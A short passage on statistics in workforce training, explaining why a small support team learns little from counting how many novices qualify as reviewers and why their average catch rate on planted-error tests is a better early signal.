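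An employer could measure that share by regularly testing novices with planted errors and counting those who reach the standard of its current reviewers. A large company would learn a lot from a few years of results, but the support team is too small for this to work well. If 0.8 novices qualify in an average year, there is about a 20% chance that none will qualify in two years, and if the rate has halved, the chance rises only to 45%. Two years without a new reviewer would therefore be weak evidence that the rate had fallen. The novices' average catch rate would be a better early sign, because all twenty contribute to it in every test.
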